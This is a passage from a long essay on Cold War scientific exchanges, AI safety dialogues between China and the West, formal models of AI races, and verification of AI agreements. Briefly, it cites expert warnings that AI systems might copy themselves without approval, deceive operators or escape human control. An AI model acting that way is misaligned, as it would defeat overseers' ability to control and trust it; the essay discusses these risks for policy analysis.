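Scientists in rival countries use the same methods, so each side can check the other's measurements without relying on its good faith. If they also meet often enough to judge each other's sincerity, officials may believe things from their own scientists that they would not believe from a foreign diplomat.

In *Unarmed forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista draws on Russian archives and interviews to argue that international networks of scientists and activists sometimes played a crucial part in moderating Soviet policy, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. His *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023) adds that Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them privileged access, while American scientists had to compete with other groups for a hearing. A scientist who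 was persuaded could therefore have more influence on policy in Moscow than in Washington.

Evangelista also lists conditions that helped, including rough equality in weapons and the cost of the arms race. These conditions make the scientists' influence hard to measure, since a government that already wants to save money may welcome experts who give it a respectable reason to do so.

### The 1958 conference on detecting nuclear tests

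In spring 1958 Eisenhower proposed that Western and Soviet experts study whether a ban on nuclear tests could be monitored. Khrushchev objected at first that a test ban was a political matter, then agreed. The experts met in Geneva on 1 July. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, show that the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible, while the Soviets thought a treaty would follow anyway and that they were there to prepare it.

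The experts soon agreed on how to detect tests in the air and at sea. Underground tests were harder, because only seismic waves would reveal them and earthquakes make such waves too. The experts also had very little evidence, since only one underground nuclear test had taken place, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion in Nevada.

The experts had one accepted way of telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the first wave lifts the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake, the ground at some stations first moves down. Western experts pointed out that anyone could fake this sign by switching a few wires in the instrument, so they would not rely on stations run by the country under suspicion.

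The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 posts. The head of the British delegation, William Penney, suggested 160 to 170, which he thought could identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. On 21 August both sides recommended a network based on Penney's plan. They did not settle who would decide when inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious event.

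Treaty negotiations opened in October, but the experts' agreement soon broke down. In January 1959 the American delegate told the Soviets that new tests in Nevada had shown that detection was harder than expected, and that the network's threshold would be about 20 kilotons instead of five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions.

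Albert Latter, of the RAND Corporation, then calculated that a cheat who set off a bomb in a huge underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Latter and the physicist Hans Bethe presented this theory in Geneva. Bethe recalled that the Soviet scientists seemed stunned that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale. The Soviets eventually accepted the theory but said nobody had shown that it would work in practice. The meeting ended without a joint statement, and each delegation wrote its own annex.

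Some of the alarming estimates were very wrong. Romney had put the number of these earthquakes at 100 to 500 a year, but by the early 1970s seismologists had found that it was approximately zero. American experiments with chemical explosives supported the cavity theory, but the reduction was less than 300-fold.

The experts also misjudged how seismic magnitude relates to the size of an explosion. In 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75. The Soviet Union accepted that threshold but not the American terms for inspections. In the table, m is the magnitude and Y is the explosive yield in kilotons.

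| Basis for the estimate | Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| American assumption in 1960 | m = 3.9 + 0.67 log Y | about 19 kilotons |
| Later data from Nevada | m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | about 10 kilotons |
| Later data from the main Soviet test site | m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | about 2.5 kilotons |

The same limit would thus have allowed American explosions about four times as large as Soviet ones. An early clue came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia. They reported seismic waves as strong as those from a five-kiloton nuclear explosion in Nevada, and modern formulas confirm this. Latter would not accept the figure because the Soviets had given no details to support it. The report would have made a test ban look easier to monitor, but American scientists could not check it.

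In 1963 the two governments settled for a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. More than 1,500 underground tests followed over the next three decades. Richards and Zavales conclude that the network proposed in 1958 would have performed far better than its designers expected. The dispute led the United States to fund much more research, including a worldwide network of about 125 standard seismic stations.

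### Pugwash and missile defence

The Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 with money from the Canadian-American businessman Cyrus Eaton, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. They were an early form of track-two dialogue, in which private people from rival countries hold talks but cannot commit their governments. At a Pugwash conference in 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested monitoring a test ban with sealed automatic seismic stations. The Soviet government took up the idea within months but offered to accept only three stations, while the US government wanted about seven.

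Pugwash's best-known success concerns missile defence. American scientists had concluded that defences against nuclear missiles would make both countries less safe. If one side built them, the other's cheapest response would be to build more missiles. In a crisis, each side would also have a reason to strike first, because its defences would then only have to stop the missiles the enemy had left.

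In meetings in 1964, the Americans proposed a treaty to limit missile defences. Many Soviet scientists at first found this strange, since defending one's own cities seemed harmless. Von Hippel writes in *Arms control physics the new Soviet connection* that two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, later helped to persuade their government. The two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972.

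*Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig 1996) gives much of the credit to Pugwash and to a smaller Soviet-American study group that grew out of it, led on the American side by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty. Kubbig thinks the large conferences were useful for making contact but smaller groups were needed to influence policy.

Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, checks Evangelista's account of this case claim by claim. The evidence that the talks changed scientists' minds is strong. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. There is weaker evidence that the scientists then persuaded their government, because few records survive of the advice Soviet leaders received.

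Soviet leaders may already have decided that missile defences would not work, in which case they would have given up little by signing a treaty. Rani considers this about as likely as Evangelista's view that they were still optimistic about the technology and needed persuading. That still leaves about an even chance that the scientists made a crucial difference to an important treaty. But Rani finds no sign that the scientists' friendships made either government more confident that the other would keep its word. Pugwash seems to have passed on an argument about what was in both countries' interests.

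Soviet scientists remembered the talks as important. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*, an article in Physics Today, describes a letter in which a committee of the Soviet Academy of Sciences recalled that American physicists had helped convince senior Soviet colleagues that missile defences were futile. The committee had a reason to flatter the Americans, because it wrote shortly after Ronald Reagan announced a plan for space-based defences in 1983 and was asking whether they still opposed such systems.

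### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan declined. His administration said that it could not adequately monitor even the existing 150-kiloton limit in the two countries' 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, and that the Soviet Union had probably broken that limit.

van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain why the accusation was mistaken. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the rock under the Soviet test sites carries them well. A formula based on Nevada therefore makes Soviet tests look too large. The same thing had happened with an American test in Alaska in 1965, whose yield was 80 kilotons but which the Nevada formula put at 300. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific reviewers agreed that Soviet readings needed a correction, but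 recommended only about half of what the data suggested. They wanted to be sure of not underestimating Soviet explosions.

Reagan's officials also exaggerated what the remaining uncertainty meant. Their yield estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, so 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But the chance of a 300-kiloton test being measured at 150 or less was below one in 40, and a cheat's explosion was just as likely to be overestimated as underestimated.

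Stations inside the Soviet Union could reduce the uncertainty by recording several types of wave. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, combining them gives a factor of K^(1/√Z). Three methods each accurate to a factor of two are together accurate to a factor of about 1.5, which narrows the range for a 150-kiloton explosion to between 100 and 225 kilotons.

Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, proposed a private monitoring project at a 1985 Copenhagen conference marking the centenary of Niels Bohr's birth. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had been working on a similar idea. On 28 May 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. Velikhov spent a weekend getting government approval before signing,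 according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026).

American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July, the same day the Communist Party's Central Committee passed a resolution supporting the project. The resolution, *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (CPSU Central Committee, 1986), also ordered the party's propaganda department to promote the project with an interview in *Pravda* and a television report. The Soviet leadership clearly wanted good publicity, but to get it they had to let foreigners run instruments near a secret military site.

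The stations were at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, around the Semipalatinsk test site. The team began with seismometers on the surface and planned to put more sensitive ones in boreholes about 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. The borehole seismometers would record higher frequencies than ordinary earthquake instruments, which makes small explosions easier to pick out. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) predicted that they would detect explosions as small as a few tons on the test site, and put the first year's cost at $2.4 million.

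At first the stations had no Soviet nuclear tests to record because the moratorium lasted until February 1987. The scientists measured background noise, and in September 1987 they set off three large chemical explosions to measure how well the local rock carried seismic waves. After Soviet testing resumed, the two organisations agreed to move the stations. The project was therefore better evidence that the Soviet Union would accept foreign instruments than that it would let foreigners use them to monitor its weapons programme.

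American officials were less welcoming. They would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites around the Nevada test site only if the visitors also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the US government's preferred way of measuring explosions. The Soviet scientists refused, and the NRDC had to choose the sites without them. Soviet seismologists came to Nevada two years after the Americans had reached Kazakhstan.

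The project quickly influenced Congress. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. According to the NRDC, some moderate members saw the stations as a sign that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. Negotiators from the House and Senate dropped the measure that autumn, and Congress did not impose a moratorium until 1992.

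### The Joint Verification Experiment

In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, each government let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The experiment may have resulted from the private project. Amramina and Pilipenko argue in *Советско-американский проект* that the scientists' success got the stalled test talks moving again.

The direct cause of the experiment was Reagan's demand for CORRTEX, a method in which engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast the cable shortens shows how large the explosion was. The equipment has to be in place beforehand, so CORRTEX could not detect a secret test. Van der Vink and Paine think some American officials liked it for that reason, since it let them discuss verification without getting closer to a complete test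 ban. Their article does not credit the NRDC's project with the experiment, even though Paine worked at the NRDC.

In Nevada, CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations, which the Americans had called unreliable, measured it at 140 kilotons. Both results were within the margins of error.

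The NRDC project had a clearer effect on seismology. A consortium of American universities learned from it that the Soviet Union would now accept foreign stations, and in April 1988 agreed with the Soviet Academy on a joint programme that grew into a permanent network. The Senate approved the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1990. The private project probably made it easier for Washington to believe that the Soviet Union would accept on-site measurement, but the official experiment would likely have happened without it.

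In 1987 Velikhov also took members of Congress and Cochran's group to a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which the American government said broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The visitors saw that it was an early-warning radar, unsuited to directing a missile defence. Its location still broke the treaty, as the Soviet foreign minister admitted two years later.

In July 1989 Velikhov and Cochran tested radiation detectors on the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. American negotiators had said nobody could tell nuclear-armed cruise missiles from ordinary ones without intrusive inspections. A Soviet detector on a helicopter picked up neutrons from a warhead on the ship at a distance of up to 70 metres. Soviet physicists later told the Americans that the system had also flown over American ships.

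### When scientists were misled

Other governments have used scientific contact to deceive or to spy. In November 1945, Stalin's government sent a team to question Bohr, although he told them little beyond what was in the published Smyth Report.

The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak shows how an official account that makes medical sense can mislead scientists. In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American agencies suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, helped arrange for Soviet doctors to present their evidence in the United States in 1988 and found their account plausible. Anthrax can spread through infected meat, and livestock near Sverdlovsk had died of it.

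The Soviet Union collapsed before Western scientists could investigate for themselves. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief during the outbreak, said the KGB had admitted that military work was the cause. That year Meselson took a team to the city, by then renamed Yekaterinburg, where they interviewed victims' families. Two local pathologists re-examined tissue they had kept since 1979.

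In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) plotted where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Animals had died farther along the same line, which matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. Contaminated meat would not produce such a pattern. The team concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the laboratory.

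The laboratory belonged to a much larger secret programme. The Soviet government set up Biopreparat in the early 1970s, just after signing the convention that banned biological weapons. Biopreparat looked like a civilian organisation for making vaccines and medicines, but many of its institutes developed biological weapons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, had helped persuade the leadership to start the programme. The same academy later worked with the NRDC, so a partner's scientific standing was no guarantee of its government's conduct.

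Western intelligence learned how large Biopreparat was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited some of its sites in January 1991, but their hosts kept them away from important areas. Most Soviet biologists knew little or nothing about the programme because it was compartmentalised, so even an honest colleague could give false reassurance.

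The seismic project worked better because the Americans had their own instruments on site and did not need to take their hosts' word. It also needed official backing, because Velikhov could not have let the Americans in without it. In 1988, official backing did little to establish what had happened at Sverdlovsk, because the government chose the witnesses and the evidence. Investigators learned the truth once they could question families and examine tissue themselves. Pugwash participants needed less access because they were mostly discussing an argument, which Soviet scientists could judge without seeing American secrets.

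### Scientists' talks on AI

Scientists from China and Western countries now hold similar meetings about AI. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. Their organisers include Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy itself without human approval or help people build weapons of mass destruction.

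In July 2025 the group met in Shanghai and issued a statement warning that AI systems might escape human control. It called on governments to require developers to show, with outside evaluation, that their most advanced models are safe before releasing them. It also asked countries to agree on red lines that others could verify, and urged more research on systems that are safe by design.

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have also run talks on AI and national security since 2019. In 2023, staff from OpenAI and Anthropic met Chinese experts privately in Geneva. In April 2025, more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including the United States and China, met in Singapore and drew up a shared list of research priorities for AI safety.

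It is hard to trace any government decision to these meetings. Four months after the Beijing meeting, the Chinese Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety. Yao exchanged letters with Xi Jinping that year, so he is well placed to be heard. But Chinese regulators had their own reasons for wanting more control over AI, and the timing does not show that the scientists influenced the decision. As with Pugwash, the records that could show whether they did may stay closed for decades.

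Evangelista doubts that the Soviet experience applies easily to China. Contacts between Soviet and American scientists were unusually important because the two groups had few other ways to meet, whereas Chinese and American researchers have many. It is also unclear whether Chinese scientists have the access to leaders that Velikhov had, or whether leaders could follow their advice if the security services objected.

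AI talks also have no equivalent of the seismic stations. Participants can agree that a model should not deceive its operators, but a visiting scientist usually cannot test a rival company's unreleased models. The statements so far therefore show that experts in both countries share some worries, but they are little evidence of whether either country's laboratories are acting on them.

Governments have made contact between scientists harder. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped host the 2024 dialogue, on a list of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American technology. Published research is exempt, so scientists can still discuss it, but much of the work on the most capable models is unpublished. In May the US secretary of state said the government would revoke visas for some Chinese students, including those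 in sensitive fields, though President Trump took a softer line in June. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. A science agreement that the two governments renewed in December 2024 covers only basic research and excludes AI and other critical technologies.

These restrictions have a purpose, since some AI safety research could help a rival. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) considers whether joint work would advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give the other side a chance to do harm. It finds that verification methods and shared safety protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation.

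Two countries could agree on how to report an accident without explaining how their models work. Tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen are riskier to share, because the questions may show which steps are hardest. Joint research on verification has the further advantage that scientists from both countries can check a monitoring device for hidden functions as they design it, before their governments have to decide whether to let it in.

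## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer

Bohr expected openness to calm a race, because a government that can see how far its rival has got does not have to assume the worst. But the government may also find that its rival is close behind, and hurry. Researchers have used formal models to work out which effect is stronger. The two main models cover the danger of an accident with the new technology, but not the danger of war.

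### A race that the stronger team always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

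A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety.

Suppose two teams are racing and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Both choose the same safety level s, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth es, so the team gains εes/µ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and the cut makes those wins riskier, so it also loses ε/2. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(2e).

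If each team knows only its own capability x, the expected loss from the cut becomes εx/µ, because x/µ is the chance that the rival is weaker. The gain becomes εes/[µ(1 − s′)], where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. Stronger teams take more care, which bunches the scores together and makes a given cut more likely to overtake the rival. Setting the loss equal to the gain gives s = x/(1 + e), so the weakest teams take the most risk.

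If both teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between them, Δ, matters. The weaker team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. Winning this way would give it a payoff of almost s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win, so overtaking is worthwhile if es exceeds Δ. The leader prevents this by lowering its safety level to Δ/e.

Safety can't exceed 1 in any of these cases. The table gives the average chance of disaster over all possible pairs of teams.

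| What the teams know | Chance of disaster | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 1 − µ/(2e), or 0 if µ ≥ 2e | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 1 − 2µ/[3(1 + e)], or (1 + e)²/(3µ²) if µ ≥ 1 + e | 33% | 19% | 78% |
| Both | 1 − µ/(3e), or e/µ − e²/(3µ²) if µ ≥ e | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Knowing each other's capabilities makes close races more dangerous and lopsided races safer. With e = 1, µ = 2 and capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.6 if each team knows only its own capability, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If both know how close they are, the stronger team cuts its safety level to 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. With capabilities of 1.8 and 0.4, the chance of disaster is 10 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, but if both know the gap, the leader can choose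 full safety. For these values of e and µ, close races weigh more in the average, so shared knowledge increases the danger overall.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger increases the more the teams know. That is too strong, because in the last column of the table the race is safer when each team knows both teams' capabilities than when it knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception for races with low enmity in which capability matters little.

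In "Racing to the Precipice" (2013), a race is safest when teams don't know even their own capabilities. Secrecy doesn't create that condition, because a team running a secret project usually has some idea of how well it is doing. The paper argued that AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. This is much less true of companies that now measure their models throughout training, so their realistic choice is between keeping that knowledge private and sharing it.

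The number of teams can matter more than either. With five teams instead of two, and e = 1 and µ = 2, the chances of disaster in the three cases are 60, 67 and 67 per cent.

### A race with some luck in it

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of this model but lets the weaker performer win sometimes. If a state's score is ahead by d, its chance of winning is 1/[1 + exp(−md)], where m is the race's decisiveness, or how reliably a lead turns into victory. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, and 88 per cent if m is 10. The earlier model is the extreme case in which any lead guarantees victory.

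The change matters most for rivals who know they are tied. In the earlier model, they give up safety entirely. Here, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a state's chance of winning by εm/4, which adds εmes/4 to its expected payoff, but the cut also subtracts ε/2, as before. These effects balance at a safety level of s = 2/(em). With enmity e at 0.9, each state chooses a safety level of 0.22 if m is 10 and 0.56 if m is 4. If m is 2, neither state cuts safety at all.

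In simulations with e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that shared knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge when m was above about 6, and safer when it was below. As luck becomes more important, evenly matched rivals quickly become more careful because cutting corners gains them less, while a weak state that cannot see its rival's strength changes its behaviour more slowly. Risk also rises if the eventual loser runs dangerous tests, because each state's caution then partly benefits its rival.

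They expect decisiveness to be low early in a field's development and high when a new technology improves on an existing one. Nobody has measured it for AI. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell at a fairly steady rate for four years, which suggests that effort turned predictably into progress and that decisiveness is high. The sudden acceleration in 2026 suggests that luck plays a larger role. States act on how high they believe decisiveness is, so exaggerated claims that progress is certain could make a race more dangerous.

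Models also differ on whether a wide gap between rivals lowers the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy risky technology, finds that a lagging state with little capability or only moderate hostility waits to deploy until it has caught up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work in which a wider gap increases the risk if hostility is high.

### How well the models fit past races

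Emery-Xu and colleagues compare their results with four cases. The United States learned from Sputnik in October 1957 that it was slightly behind. Eisenhower, who had given the American satellite low priority, sped it up, and it launched within four months. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, without setting off a race. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but did not try to catch up with countries that were openly far ahead.

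The fourth case is the missile gap. They argue that the United States built missiles quickly because it wrongly thought it was behind, and that the Soviet Union might have prevented this by proving how few it had. But according to their own figures, the United States kept building after it learned in 1961 that it was well ahead, with 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and it had more than 1,000 by 1965.

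These cases mostly concern how fast states armed, whereas the models concern how careful states were. Each state in the models also has a fixed budget, so it can go faster only by taking fewer precautions. Real governments can spend more, as the United States did on missiles, and might keep the same precautions.

### The German bomb that nobody was building

The fear of a German bomb seems to be the best argument for knowing more about a rival. McGeorge Bundy wrote in The New York Review of Books that a false fear of what Hitler might be doing spurred Roosevelt's decision to give the bomb top priority. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter in 1939 urging Roosevelt to act, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

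*How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) concludes that Germany never started a bomb programme. Its uranium project cost an estimated 10 million marks, while the Manhattan Project cost $2 billion. The German scientists never properly understood how a bomb would work, and nobody asked them for the kind of analysis a government could have based a decision on. The historian Mark Walker thinks they did as much as they could with the resources they had, but agrees that the Nazi state never made the necessary industrial effort.

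The fear was still reasonable at first, since German chemists had discovered fission and the army had a secret project by 1939. Popp and colleagues think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a determined effort by about mid-1940. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) finds it surprising that Britain and the United States seem to have done very little spying on the German programme, although they went to great lengths to sabotage the plants that made its heavy water. American teams searched for the programme in earnest only after the Normandy landings in 1944.

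Better intelligence might not have stopped the Manhattan Project, because fear of a German bomb was not enough to start it. American officials also had to believe that a bomb would work. For more than two years after Einstein's letter, a weak committee ran the American programme with little money. The United States committed large resources after British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was practical and one of them, Mark Oliphant, flew to America to find out why the Americans had not responded.

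The project also continued after the fear of a German bomb had gone. *Rotblat Account* recounts how Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, when it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. Many colleagues who had joined for the same reason as Rotblat stayed. Some wanted to see whether the theory was right, some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. The intelligence chief insisted that Rotblat tell nobody the real reason for leaving, which made it harder for others to consider following. In March 1944, Groves had remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

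Edward Teller and some other physicists had worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed this was very unlikely, but they remained uneasy until the first test, in July 1945. Germany had surrendered two months earlier, so fear of Germany cannot explain why the government went ahead then.

The Soviet Union had the opposite problem, since its spies kept it well informed. In early 1942 it learned that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb. Ord writes that it expanded its own programme that year, and again immediately after Hiroshima. Stalin's government competed harder when it found itself far behind, whereas a state in that position competes less in the models. It could still gain a great deal by coming second, because its own bomb would end the first country's monopoly, a benefit that a model with one winner leaves out.

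### Preventive war and what Washington did not know

Knowing about a rival's progress can also lead to an attack. Between 1945 and 1949 some Americans wanted to use force before the Soviet Union could get atomic weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe list the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among them. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. The historian Gentile finds that the idea of a preventive attack was widespread and influenced postwar planning, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because it went against the American ideal of never striking first.

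The philosopher Bertrand Russell is the best-known name on the list. Perkins (1994) distinguishes between saying that the West should attack and saying that it should attack if the Soviets refused certain terms. Russell hoped the threat of war would make them accept world government or international control of atomic energy. But one listener remembered Russell saying in a speech that America had to attack before the Soviet Union got the bomb.

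Zaidi and Dafoe think American ignorance may have helped to prevent a war. Many officials were so confident of a long monopoly that they opposed setting up a system to detect Soviet tests. Credible news of rapid Soviet progress might have given supporters of an attack the occasion they lacked. If so, the mistaken forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb did some good as well as harm, because they made both an attack and an agreement seem less urgent.

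The United States had other reasons not to attack. Its public was tired of war, it still had few atomic bombs, and bombing the Soviet Union would probably have led the Soviets to occupy much of Europe. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study written for the Pentagon, judges that the most important reason was probably a strong moral aversion to starting a war.

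The discovery of the Soviet test in September 1949 shows some of the effects such news could have. By February 1950 *Newsweek* was reporting that some members of Congress had begun to speculate about preventive war, previously "an almost forbidden subject", and public support for it grew after that. The government still did not attack. This is an imperfect test, because by then it was too late to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. News in 1947 that it was two years away might have had more effect.

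An attack would also have required knowing where the Soviet plants were, and American planners had great difficulty choosing targets. The Soviet Union could in principle have shown how far its programme had advanced without revealing where its plants were, but inspectors visiting mines and plants would have learned both.

### What a government might learn about its rival

So far "information" has mostly meant knowledge of who is ahead. Other kinds may have quite different effects.

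Learning about a rival's intentions changes how bad a government expects losing to be. In the models, enmity (e) is fixed and known to everyone, but the table gives an idea of how much it matters. With µ at 2, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 42 to 23 per cent if both capabilities are known, and from 33 to 19 per cent if they are private. Both reductions exceed the difference between shared and private knowledge. But a government might learn that its rival is more hostile than it thought, which would make disaster more likely.

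Knowing how careful a rival is can reassure a team or tempt it to take more risk. In the race between capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0 with e = 1, suppose the leader announces a safety level of 0.6 and keeps to it. The other team can win by choosing any level below 0.4, and it would rather take that risk than lose. An openly cautious leader may therefore tempt a less cautious rival to overtake it, unless the rival has agreed to be careful too.

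Knowledge of the technology's dangers should make everyone more careful without revealing who is ahead. In both models, the rivals already understand how likely a disaster is, and it would hurt them equally. If one state underestimates the danger, evidence of the danger could reduce the risk for both. The essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that rivals may interpret the same technical uncertainty differently, and that even officials and scientists within one government do so. A warning can also show rivals what is possible. If a company reports that its unreleased model can design a pathogen, its rivals learn about the danger but also that such a model can be built.

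### Bargains and repeated dealings

The rivals in both models choose once and cannot negotiate. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a race that unfolds over time, in which the laggard can promise not to pursue a dangerous technology in return for other discoveries from the leader. Such a pact can hold without an outside enforcer, because the leader can stop sharing if the laggard breaks its promise. When the rewards for being first are high, the pact works only if the gap between the two sides is within a certain range. They would need to know roughly how large the gap was to tell whether a deal was possible, so information that makes an unregulated race more dangerous might also help to end it.

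The models also assume that whatever the rivals know is true. Real governments bluff, as Khrushchev did about missiles.

Verification would change the outcome of the original race too. Suppose e is 0.5 and both teams know that the leader is ahead by 0.2. Without an agreement, the leader lowers its safety to 0.4, giving it a payoff of 0.4 and the laggard 0.2. If both agreed on full safety, the leader would get 1 and the laggard 0.5, so both would be better off. But the laggard could then cheat by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, which would win it the race and raise its payoff to almost 0.8. The agreement would hold only if the leader could detect that cut in time to respond.

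## Whether rules on AI can be checked without giving away secrets

A promise to take precautions means little to a rival that cannot tell whether the other side is keeping it. Inspectors would have to see different things depending on what the agreement limits.

| What the agreement limits | Possible rule | What inspectors would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Training size | No training run may use more than a set number of calculations | How many chips a country has and what they are computing |
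| Capability | No model may score above a set level on a test of dangerous knowledge | That the model they test is the real one, and that no stronger one exists elsewhere |
| Deployment | Nobody may use a model on a large scale until its risks are under control | Which models are running, and sometimes what users ask and what the models answer |
| Required tests | Every frontier model must pass safety tests before release | That the results are genuine and that no model skipped the tests |

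A limit on training size is the simplest of these rules, but proposals differ widely on where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. A limit that inspectors can check may also miss the danger, as in the dispute over pretraining loss.

Inspectors checking any of these rules have to get close to things that companies and governments badly want to hide. These secrets include a model's weights and training code, which would help a rival build the next model. Data centres also hold customers' conversations and documents, and an army or intelligence service may be using some of the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a government might come to guard its models and code as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

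Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND Corporation, break the inspectors' task into four questions:

- Did the chips do the work that their owner declared?
- Did that work obey the rules?
- Did the known data centres also do any large undeclared work?
- Does anyone have a large data centre, or a large collection of chips, that nobody has declared?

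Inspectors need good answers to all four, because a government that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. They describe six largely separate ways of checking it: security features inside the chips, taps on network cables, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

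### Finding and counting the chips

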